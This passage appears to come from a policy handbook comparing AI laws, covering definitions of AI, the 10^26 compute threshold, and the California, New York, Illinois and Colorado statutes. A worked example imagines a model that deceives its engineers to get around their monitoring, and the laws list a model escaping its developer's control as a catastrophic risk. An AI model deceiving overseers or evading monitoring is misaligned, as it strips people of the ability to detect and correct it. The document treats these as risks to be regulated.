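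The Algorithmic Accountability Act avoids the problem by defining the software it covers by its use. The 2019 version covers any computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a human make one, including the résumé tool. A 2022 rewrite extends to any software whose result serves as a basis for a decision. Critics complained that it would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the rewrite, replies that a spreadsheet can matter a great deal if an employer uses it to decide whom to hire.

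California's privacy agency narrowed the same idea in 2025. Its rules cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may well do this for the top twenty applicants, but nobody does it for the others, so the tool is probably covered. It would fall outside the rules if the recruiter read every résumé.

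The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI excludes the tool because it requires a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test, under which a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

A company that asks only whether its product is AI will often misjudge its duties. The terms used alongside the definition usually matter more, such as "consequential decision" or "deployer" (a company that uses an AI system). Colorado's original act defined AI broadly, but most of its duties concerned systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions. A state that copies the definition without these other terms may end up with a much broader or narrower law than the one it copied.

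Lawmakers who copy a definition also copy its faults. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. Most of the official definitions derived from the OECD's, which never clearly separated a model from the system around it. Laws increasingly give different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems. If a company adds a search function or a filter to another company's model, it can be unclear which of them is responsible for the result. Sun, Parker and colleagues expect the ambiguity to cause practical problems, but give few cases in which it decided the outcome.

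### What the ACLU and Brown University found in 1,804 bills

The handbook traces definitions from law to law by close reading. Pham and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used software to look for copying on a larger scale. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and 1,564 in the states. They searched by keyword and dropped budget bills and those that mentioned the subject only in passing. Of the bills collected, 542 were on synthetic media and generative AI, 531 on task forces, and 319 on consumer protection and the regulation of systems, with some bills in more than one group.

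They then compared every bill with three model bills, which are templates written for legislators in several states to adapt. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote and promoted one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with businesses, finished the third, the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, in August 2024.

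The software split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. It scored how closely each sentence in a model bill matched the text of a real bill, based on the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A score of 80 percent counted as a match, and a bill was "highly similar" if at least ten sentences from the model bill matched.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
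|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

There were at most 25 matches, about 1.4 percent of the 1,804 bills in the sample. That share understates the influence of the model bills, because most of the bills in the sample dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes. But the 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts still equal less than 7 percent of the 319 consumer protection bills.

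The closest copy was the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU had endorsed. It followed the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but left out the part on data security. Workday's text was used less after The Record reported in March 2024 that parts of it had appeared in several state bills. Pham and colleagues think the publicity may partly explain the drop, though a single bill in a few months of 2025 is weak evidence of a trend.

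Some bills appear to predate the texts they resemble. Four bills from 2023 resemble a Lawyers' Committee text published that December, and two bills from 2024 resemble an ALEC text finished that August, after most legislatures had adjourned. Legislators may have seen early drafts, or the organizations may have copied the bills. According to the study, it is unclear whether bills copied the Workday text or the reverse.

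For definitions, the bigger limitation is the threshold of ten sentences. A definition is often a single sentence, so a bill could copy the OECD's definition of AI word for word and still not count as similar if the rest was original. The study also compared bills only with the three templates, so it would miss a bill copied from Colorado's act. Paraphrased bills can fall below the threshold too, as did a Connecticut bill that The Record had linked to Workday's text. The researchers cut 245 long bills down to the passages around their keywords, keeping 23 percent of the words on average, and left out Puerto Rico's bills, which are in Spanish. The count is best read as a minimum for wholesale copying. It is a poor measure of borrowed definitions, which are probably much more common.

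State guidance on AI in schools shows small-scale borrowing more clearly, because the documents often cite their sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Of these, 78 percent cited TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance, and some reproduced its text almost word for word. Documents that cited other states mostly cited a few early ones, such as Washington and Oregon, which was the first to publish, in August 2023. The documents' emphasis was unrelated to a state's demographics, resources or party politics, as one might expect if education departments were borrowing text more than working out local needs. Fewer than half of the documents commit to a schedule for review, so a state may go on using borrowed text after the original has changed. However, guidance is not binding, and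 legislators probably take more care with text that carries penalties.

### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

The number that state laws use to define a frontier model began as a temporary measure. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models," which it defined mostly by dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Commerce Department was supposed to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

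California legislators put the 10^26 figure into a 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They used it again in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Biden administration also adopted it in a January 2025 rule on exports. President Trump revoked the executive order when he took office, and the Commerce Department abandoned the export rule that May. The figure remains in the laws of California, Illinois and New York, which amended its law in 2026.

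The executive order used the computing threshold as a temporary trigger, alongside a definition based on dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 uses the threshold to define a frontier model and leaves dangerous abilities out of the definition. It also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, since developers now get much of their improvement at that stage.

Some critics argue on technical grounds that computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary and points to training methods that reach the same performance with much less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts such thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, but notes that better data and algorithms raise a model's abilities without more computing. Miranda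 Bogen, who wrote the handbook's entry on SB 53, adds that the law may miss small models trained to imitate large ones. It may also miss the computing a model uses to reason after its release. A developer could also design a model to stay just under the threshold.

Supporters say a computing threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The threshold also kept SB 53 narrow. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, wanted the law to cover only a few well-funded companies and their most advanced models.

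Outsiders have more trouble checking how much compute a model was trained with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates training compute from benchmark scores when developers do not publish the figures. In tests on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 6 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of that size the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Regulators who cannot see a company's records have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

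The threshold will also cover many more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates that two public models exceeded 10^26 operations in April 2025. They projected the growth of the world's AI computing, assumed a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of recent years. They forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148.

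Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It forecast about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

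If the forecasts are even roughly right, a definition written for a few of the most advanced models will come to cover dozens, many of them ordinary by then. Lawmakers could instead define the frontier relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a competitor's training run, whose size might be secret, could then change whether the law covers a developer.

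SB 53 limits the problem in two ways. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the number of companies subject to them should grow more slowly than the number of covered models. The California Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year and recommend changes. However, only the legislature can adopt those changes, and if California raises its threshold alone, the three states will no longer share a definition. The shared definition makes compliance easier now, but the wish to keep it could become a reason to leave an outdated threshold in place.

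Bogen notes that critics attacked the threshold in SB 53 less loudly than those in earlier bills, probably in part because similar numbers were by then familiar from other prominent legislation. The evidence for the threshold had not improved much.

### How Nevada replaced its definitions

Early definitions do not always last. Nevada's 2011 law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself without a human's active intervention. The law defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings." Congress first wrote a definition of AI into law seven years later.

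Both definitions had obvious faults. A car that parks itself also uses sensors and software to drive briefly without help, so the law arguably covered features drivers could already buy. A car that navigated by laser scans and stored maps, without GPS, might not have counted at all. Mimicking people was also the wrong goal for a technology meant to drive better than they do.

In early 2012, Nevada's motor vehicle department dealt with the first fault by issuing rules that excluded ordinary driver assistance. In 2013 the legislature adopted a definition based on whether the technology could drive without a human's active control or monitoring. In 2017 it switched to J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. By then the definition of artificial intelligence had disappeared from the law.

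SAE first published J3016 in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, based on whether the human or the system steers and brakes, watches the road, and takes over when something goes wrong, and on whether the system works everywhere or only in certain conditions. Under Nevada's current law, a vehicle is autonomous if its system is designed for level 3, 4 or 5. A level 2 car does not count because the driver must watch the road, even though the car can steer and brake by itself.

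In 2016 the federal road-safety agency made the same change, replacing its own five-level scale from 2013 with SAE's J3016. After that, states that wanted to define a self-driving car had an obvious text to use, and many cited J3016 or borrowed its vocabulary.

The old definitions were easy to replace. Only a handful of companies were testing cars in Nevada, courts had not built up a body of rulings on the wording, carmakers had good reason to want it fixed, and engineers had agreed on a better definition. SAE has revised J3016 several times, so a statute that cites one edition of the standard can become outdated, but updating a citation is much easier than agreeing on a new definition.

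### Which AI definitions are likely to last

AI meets only some of the conditions that made change easy in Nevada. Few courts have ruled on AI definitions, but AI has no engineering standard comparable to J3016 for cars. J3016 works because driving is one activity with parts that engineers can list, whereas AI covers chatbots, résumé scoring and weather forecasting, and no single scale ranks them all. The international standards bodies have published their own definition of an AI system, but lawmakers have mostly kept using the OECD's.

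Whether a bad definition gets fixed also depends on whom it hurts. Carmakers wanted Nevada's fixed. The circular definition in the credit reporting law benefits data brokers and has lasted for more than fifty years. The 2020 federal definition of AI falls between these two cases. The OECD replaced the text behind it in 2023, but Congress has not updated the federal definition, and presidents of both parties used it in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on the definition, wants Congress to update it, but its faults have not hurt any organized group badly enough to force a change.

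Some rules are easier to change because an agency can do it. The European Commission can revise its 10^23 figure by issuing new guidance. Federal agencies in the United States have had less freedom to reinterpret unclear statutes since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings, so Congress's original wording matters more. State agencies' powers vary. California's privacy agency was able to write its own definition of automated decision-making because the legislature had left the term open.

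The OECD's wording is the most likely to last, because it is vague enough to be easy to keep and the terms around it decide most of the hard cases. Those terms are more likely to change, because they determine who has to spend money. Colorado changed its own in 2026, after postponing the original act. The future of the 10^26 threshold is the hardest to predict. Its faults will become obvious as more models cross it, but the companies it covers may prefer an outdated number that three states share to a better one that only one state uses.

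Legislators can also leave AI undefined. Nicholas Garcia recommends this in the handbook's closing chapter where the harm does not depend on the technology, and warns that definitions tied to current technology can become outdated. Early American telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators later struggled to fit internet traffic into it. Laws against discrimination in hiring already apply to the staffing firm's formula, whether or not anyone would call it AI. But they do not require the firm to tell applicants that a formula rejected them, and a law that did would have to describe the formula in some way.

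## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governors signed the three state laws on frontier models in September 2025 (California), December 2025 (New York) and July 2026 (Illinois). Long passages of the laws are identical. The shared text came out of a debate over a much stricter California bill that failed in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, along with some modified versions of them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), before training began a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol showing how it would take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in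 damage.

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* also prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required annual independent audits from 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, later described this as strict liability, or liability without fault, but the bill's duty of reasonable care is closer to ordinary negligence. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had duties, including checking their customers' identities.

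These requirements went beyond anything under discussion in Europe. Negotiators of the EU AI Act never considered mandatory shutdown powers or duties for computing providers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, were among the bill's co-sponsors. (In California, an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill.) Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, also supported it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, whose chief strategy officer had written to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta and Google also opposed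 the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and the legislature made several, such as dropping a proposed state agency. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

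The law he signed a year later, SB 53, does not resolve that objection. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so it does no more about small, dangerous models. The two differ more in their requirements, as SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and audit.

### The California expert report and SB 53

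When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to advise on what should replace it. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It emphasized transparency, on the grounds that outsiders cannot study or manage risks they know nothing about. It also supported third-party evaluations of models and protection for whistleblowers.

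Wiener had already introduced SB 53 that January. It began with the least disputed parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. After the report appeared he added duties to disclose. The legislature then changed the bill several more times before passing it in September:

- Audits: a requirement to hire an independent evaluator went in during July and came out before final passage, according to CSIS.
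- Harm threshold: an early committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the number of people to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.
- Incident reports: these first went to the attorney general. They now go to the Office of Emergency Services.
- Smaller developers: one version told the attorney general to propose an extension of the law if smaller companies came to pose catastrophic risks. The final text drops this. A later analysis by the California State Assembly shows what smaller developers received instead, a lighter set of duties for those that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold.

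Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, together with the Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. Anthropic proposed its own transparency law in July 2025, limited to the largest developers, and endorsed SB 53 in September. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with the federal government. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

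The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, when it applies safeguards, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need in order to copy the model), and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer does not follow its framework. The state does not decide how safe a model has to be, so a company could comply with a weak framework. However, the framework would be public, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

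Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. Only those above the $500 million revenue threshold must also publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### New York's act as passed, signed and amended

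New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had started from a bill closer to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, RAISE covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A second tier covered cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one). CSIS thinks legislators added it because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low reported cost alarmed American policymakers in January 2025.

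The act also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as PYMNTS reported. The first draft included audits and whistleblower protections, but neither is in the law today. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audits. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, worried publicly that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position.

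New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature amend it soon afterward, a practice known as a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with RAISE in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing and called for a federal law. Other parts of the industry remained hostile. A political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

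The amendment that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the act's entire operative text, so the version that legislators passed in June 2025 will never take effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new text as closely tracking California's law in many respects but differing in a few important ways. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases, the tier for distilled models and the $100 million cost test, and it cut maximum penalties by 90%.

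New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added requirements that California does not have. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office that names their owners, renew it at least every two years and share the cost of running the office. The office can also write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. The act still has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

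Even the copied passages differ slightly. A framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A vague framework might satisfy the first wording but not the second, though no court has yet ruled on this.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois legislators began 2026 with two different bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) followed California's law so closely that it included an "ILCompute" public computing cluster. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB4705* (Illinois General Assembly) covered large chatbot providers and child protection as well as frontier models, and required third-party audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, has the title and structure of Edly-Allen's bill, plus audits like those in Didech's. It leaves out the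 computing cluster and the chatbot rules.

At the signing, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He argued that in each case government built safeguards so that people could trust the technology, rather than banning it or leaving it alone. Illinois is the first state to enact audit requirements for frontier developers, after such requirements failed in California in 2024 and 2025 and in New York.

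The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the review to take place on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

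The audit checks compliance with only one section of the act, the one on frameworks, disclosures and truthful statements. An auditor would examine whether a company followed its framework, but would have no duty to judge whether the framework was good enough or to test the model. Reporting incidents to the state falls under a different section, so the audit covers it only indirectly, because the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

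CSIS worries that placing obligations, and possibly penalties, on evaluators could discourage a young profession of independent researchers. The enacted text gives some reason for this worry because it specifies what an auditor's report must contain and who is competent to write one. However, only developers face penalties for failing to comply.

### The three laws side by side

The table gives the terms of SB 53 as signed in 2025, RAISE as amended in 2026 and the Illinois act of 2026.

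| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | General-purpose, trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Harm threshold for a "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
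| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
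| Registration and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and none of the laws lets members of the public sue over a violation. California does let safety employees sue if a company retaliates against them.

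The first three rows are the same in every state, and so is the wording of the list of risks. A catastrophic risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

One small exception is the definition of AI. California and New York use wording close to the OECD's, while Illinois refers to the definition in its Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a law on imitations of people's voices and appearance. The difference probably has no practical effect, because the computing threshold determines which models the laws cover.

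### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2027 and offers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 1, 2028, its engineers establish that the model deceived them during ordinary internal use to get around their monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The deception is a critical safety incident under all three laws, even though nobody has been hurt.

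California allows 15 days, so the report is due by March 16. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so reports to both are due by 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 4. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on March 2.

The 72 hours may have started before March 1. In Illinois they start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an engineer had that evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 28, the Illinois deadline would be 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 2. New York's act counts from either reasonable belief or a determination that an incident occurred, and does not specify which applies when the two times differ. California counts from the discovery of the incident.

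Only Illinois requires an audit, and whether a developer has that duty by March 1, 2028 depends on when it qualified as large. A developer that already qualified in 2027, based on its 2026 revenue, has had the duty since January 1, 2028. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 became large on January 1, 2028, and its 90-day allowance runs until March 31. In California and New York, a large developer must only disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments.

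With $400 million in revenue, the same company is still a frontier developer because of its model. It must report the incident by the same deadlines in all three states, but none of them requires it to have an audit or publish a framework. The civil penalties for late reporting apply only to large developers, so it faces no fine under any of the three laws even if it misses every deadline. If a bigger company controls it, its revenue total is higher because affiliates' revenue counts.

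The fines are small even for the larger company. A first late report could cost it at most $1 million in each state, about 0.17 percent of $600 million. For a company of this size, the fine probably matters less than the attention that a lawsuit by an attorney general would attract.

### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, Illinois's SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the European Union's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that 20 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal. CSIS found that all nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find.

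The rules differed in what they governed. SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers as well as developers. The EU applies its heaviest duties to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its AI Office can also apply them to individual smaller models. European rules also cover risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the European and American thresholds and only three above the American one. The count of three is probably low because not every developer discloses its training compute.

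The three American laws in force or soon to be cover the same models, companies and risks, but differ in how they govern them, with different rules on deadlines, audits, registration and whistleblowers. CSIS understates the difference in deadlines because it gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, while the enacted law sets 72 hours. Most of the disagreement over scope that CSIS found is between the United States and Europe, or between the enacted laws and state bills that failed or are still pending.

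Michigan's pending bill shows that states could still diverge on scope. It would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing if the developer had spent at least $100 million on such models over the previous year. It would also require audits, but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS expects the bill to lose its more demanding parts as it advances, the way SB 53 and RAISE did. Massachusetts's bill already resembles SB 53.

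### Why the laws became alike so quickly

States took years to settle on a template for privacy laws, but New York rewrote its frontier AI law to match California's within six months of Newsom's signature. The most convincing explanation is that the duties were close to what the main companies already did. Both legislatures wrote in their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as a best practice. Developers can also meet the public reporting duty in a system card, which large developers already tend to publish with a new model. For the biggest companies, much of the burden is that their voluntary promises become enforceable.

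The small number of regulated companies also helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. SB 1047 would also have covered few companies, and they fought it hard because it could have stopped a release or made a developer liable for a disaster. Having few companies probably helps mainly by speeding up the bargaining. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views in nearly every forum, so wording that satisfied them in California was likely to satisfy them in New York.

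The same advisers also worked on several of the texts. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both that code and the California expert report. CSIS adds that key state legislators coordinated their bills and that many of the same civil society groups took part in both Europe and the United States. It concludes that the European and American frameworks evolved together and that neither side simply exported its rules to the other.

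CSIS also suggests that the final SB 53 produced a "lock-in effect," since RAISE and the Massachusetts bill moved toward it soon after it passed. Economists use the term more strictly when they discuss keyboard layouts. Changing the text in early 2026 would have been easy, because nobody had yet built much around it. SB 53 was attractive because the governor of a large state had signed it and the companies had shown they could accept it.

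The laws' moderate terms have also won support from some expected opponents. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS notes that even some critics of earlier state bills now see SB 53 as sensible.

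But rules that follow existing practice also keep its weaknesses. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also points to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Mythos model to selected organizations because the model is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled that decision, and a different company might have released the model. The original RAISE Act would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable, but New York dropped this provision, among others, to match California.

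### Did the states create a national standard?

Within weeks of the Illinois law's signing, lawyers disagreed over whether state frontier AI laws were converging. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes an emerging common state-level model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes the act as adding to "an emerging patchwork" of state rules.

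The case for a national standard rests on the laws' shared definitions and on deliberate copying. Hochul openly aligned New York's law with California's. Illinois legislators took whistleblower protections from California's law, and the registration requirement, 72-hour deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations from New York's.

The case against convergence is that each state has also added duties. New York shortened the deadline and introduced fees, and Illinois then added audits. A single standard would normally let a company report once, but the developer in the example above would have to notify California's emergency services office, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency separately. All three laws provide for letting compliance with a suitable federal rule replace some or all of their own requirements. None accepts a report or audit made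 under another state's law, though closely coordinated legislatures could easily have written such a provision.

The three laws are best understood as a shared set of minimum requirements to which states add. No state forbids anything that another requires, so a company that complies with Illinois's law will meet most of the other states' requirements. This makes compliance cheaper than it would be under contradictory rules, but it also gives the states little reason to stop adding requirements. The clearest risk of real divergence is in New York, where the new office can create further reporting duties without new legislation.

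Illinois has also made its audit requirement harder to remove. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least equivalent to those in the Illinois act. A federal rule based only on SB 53, without audits, would therefore leave the Illinois law fully in force unless Congress expressly overrode it.

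## Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

While New York was rewriting its frontier AI law to match California's, Colorado was replacing the first broad state law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed that law, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024 and its replacement in May 2026. The state never enforced the original. Legislators elsewhere had already borrowed from it, so it is a good test of whether the first broad law on a subject becomes the template for other states.

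### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for a tool that disadvantaged a group even if nobody intended it.

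The act applied mostly to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The label depended on how a company used the software, so a simple scoring program was high-risk if a bank used it to reject borrowers, while a far more capable chatbot that drafted emails was not.

The original act placed duties on developers and deployers. If a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a hospital, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer also had to give the hospital documents on the tool's training data, limits and bias testing. If the developer learned that the tool had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its other customers.

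The hospital needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any major modification. The assessment covered the tool's purpose, data and measured performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the hospital had done about that risk. The hospital had to keep these records but did not have to publish them.

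A company that completed the required steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, even if the result was bad, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company also had a defense if it followed a recognized risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. Paperwork was central to the act because it mostly punished companies that had not looked for discrimination.

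### The legislators' group and the bills that failed

Colorado's bill came out of an organized effort to write similar laws in many states. In 2023, Senator James Maroney of Connecticut began convening legislators on AI in a group organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, which grew to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Its members included Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's act, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. The group arranged in advance for states to learn from and copy one another, so that companies would face similar laws from the start.

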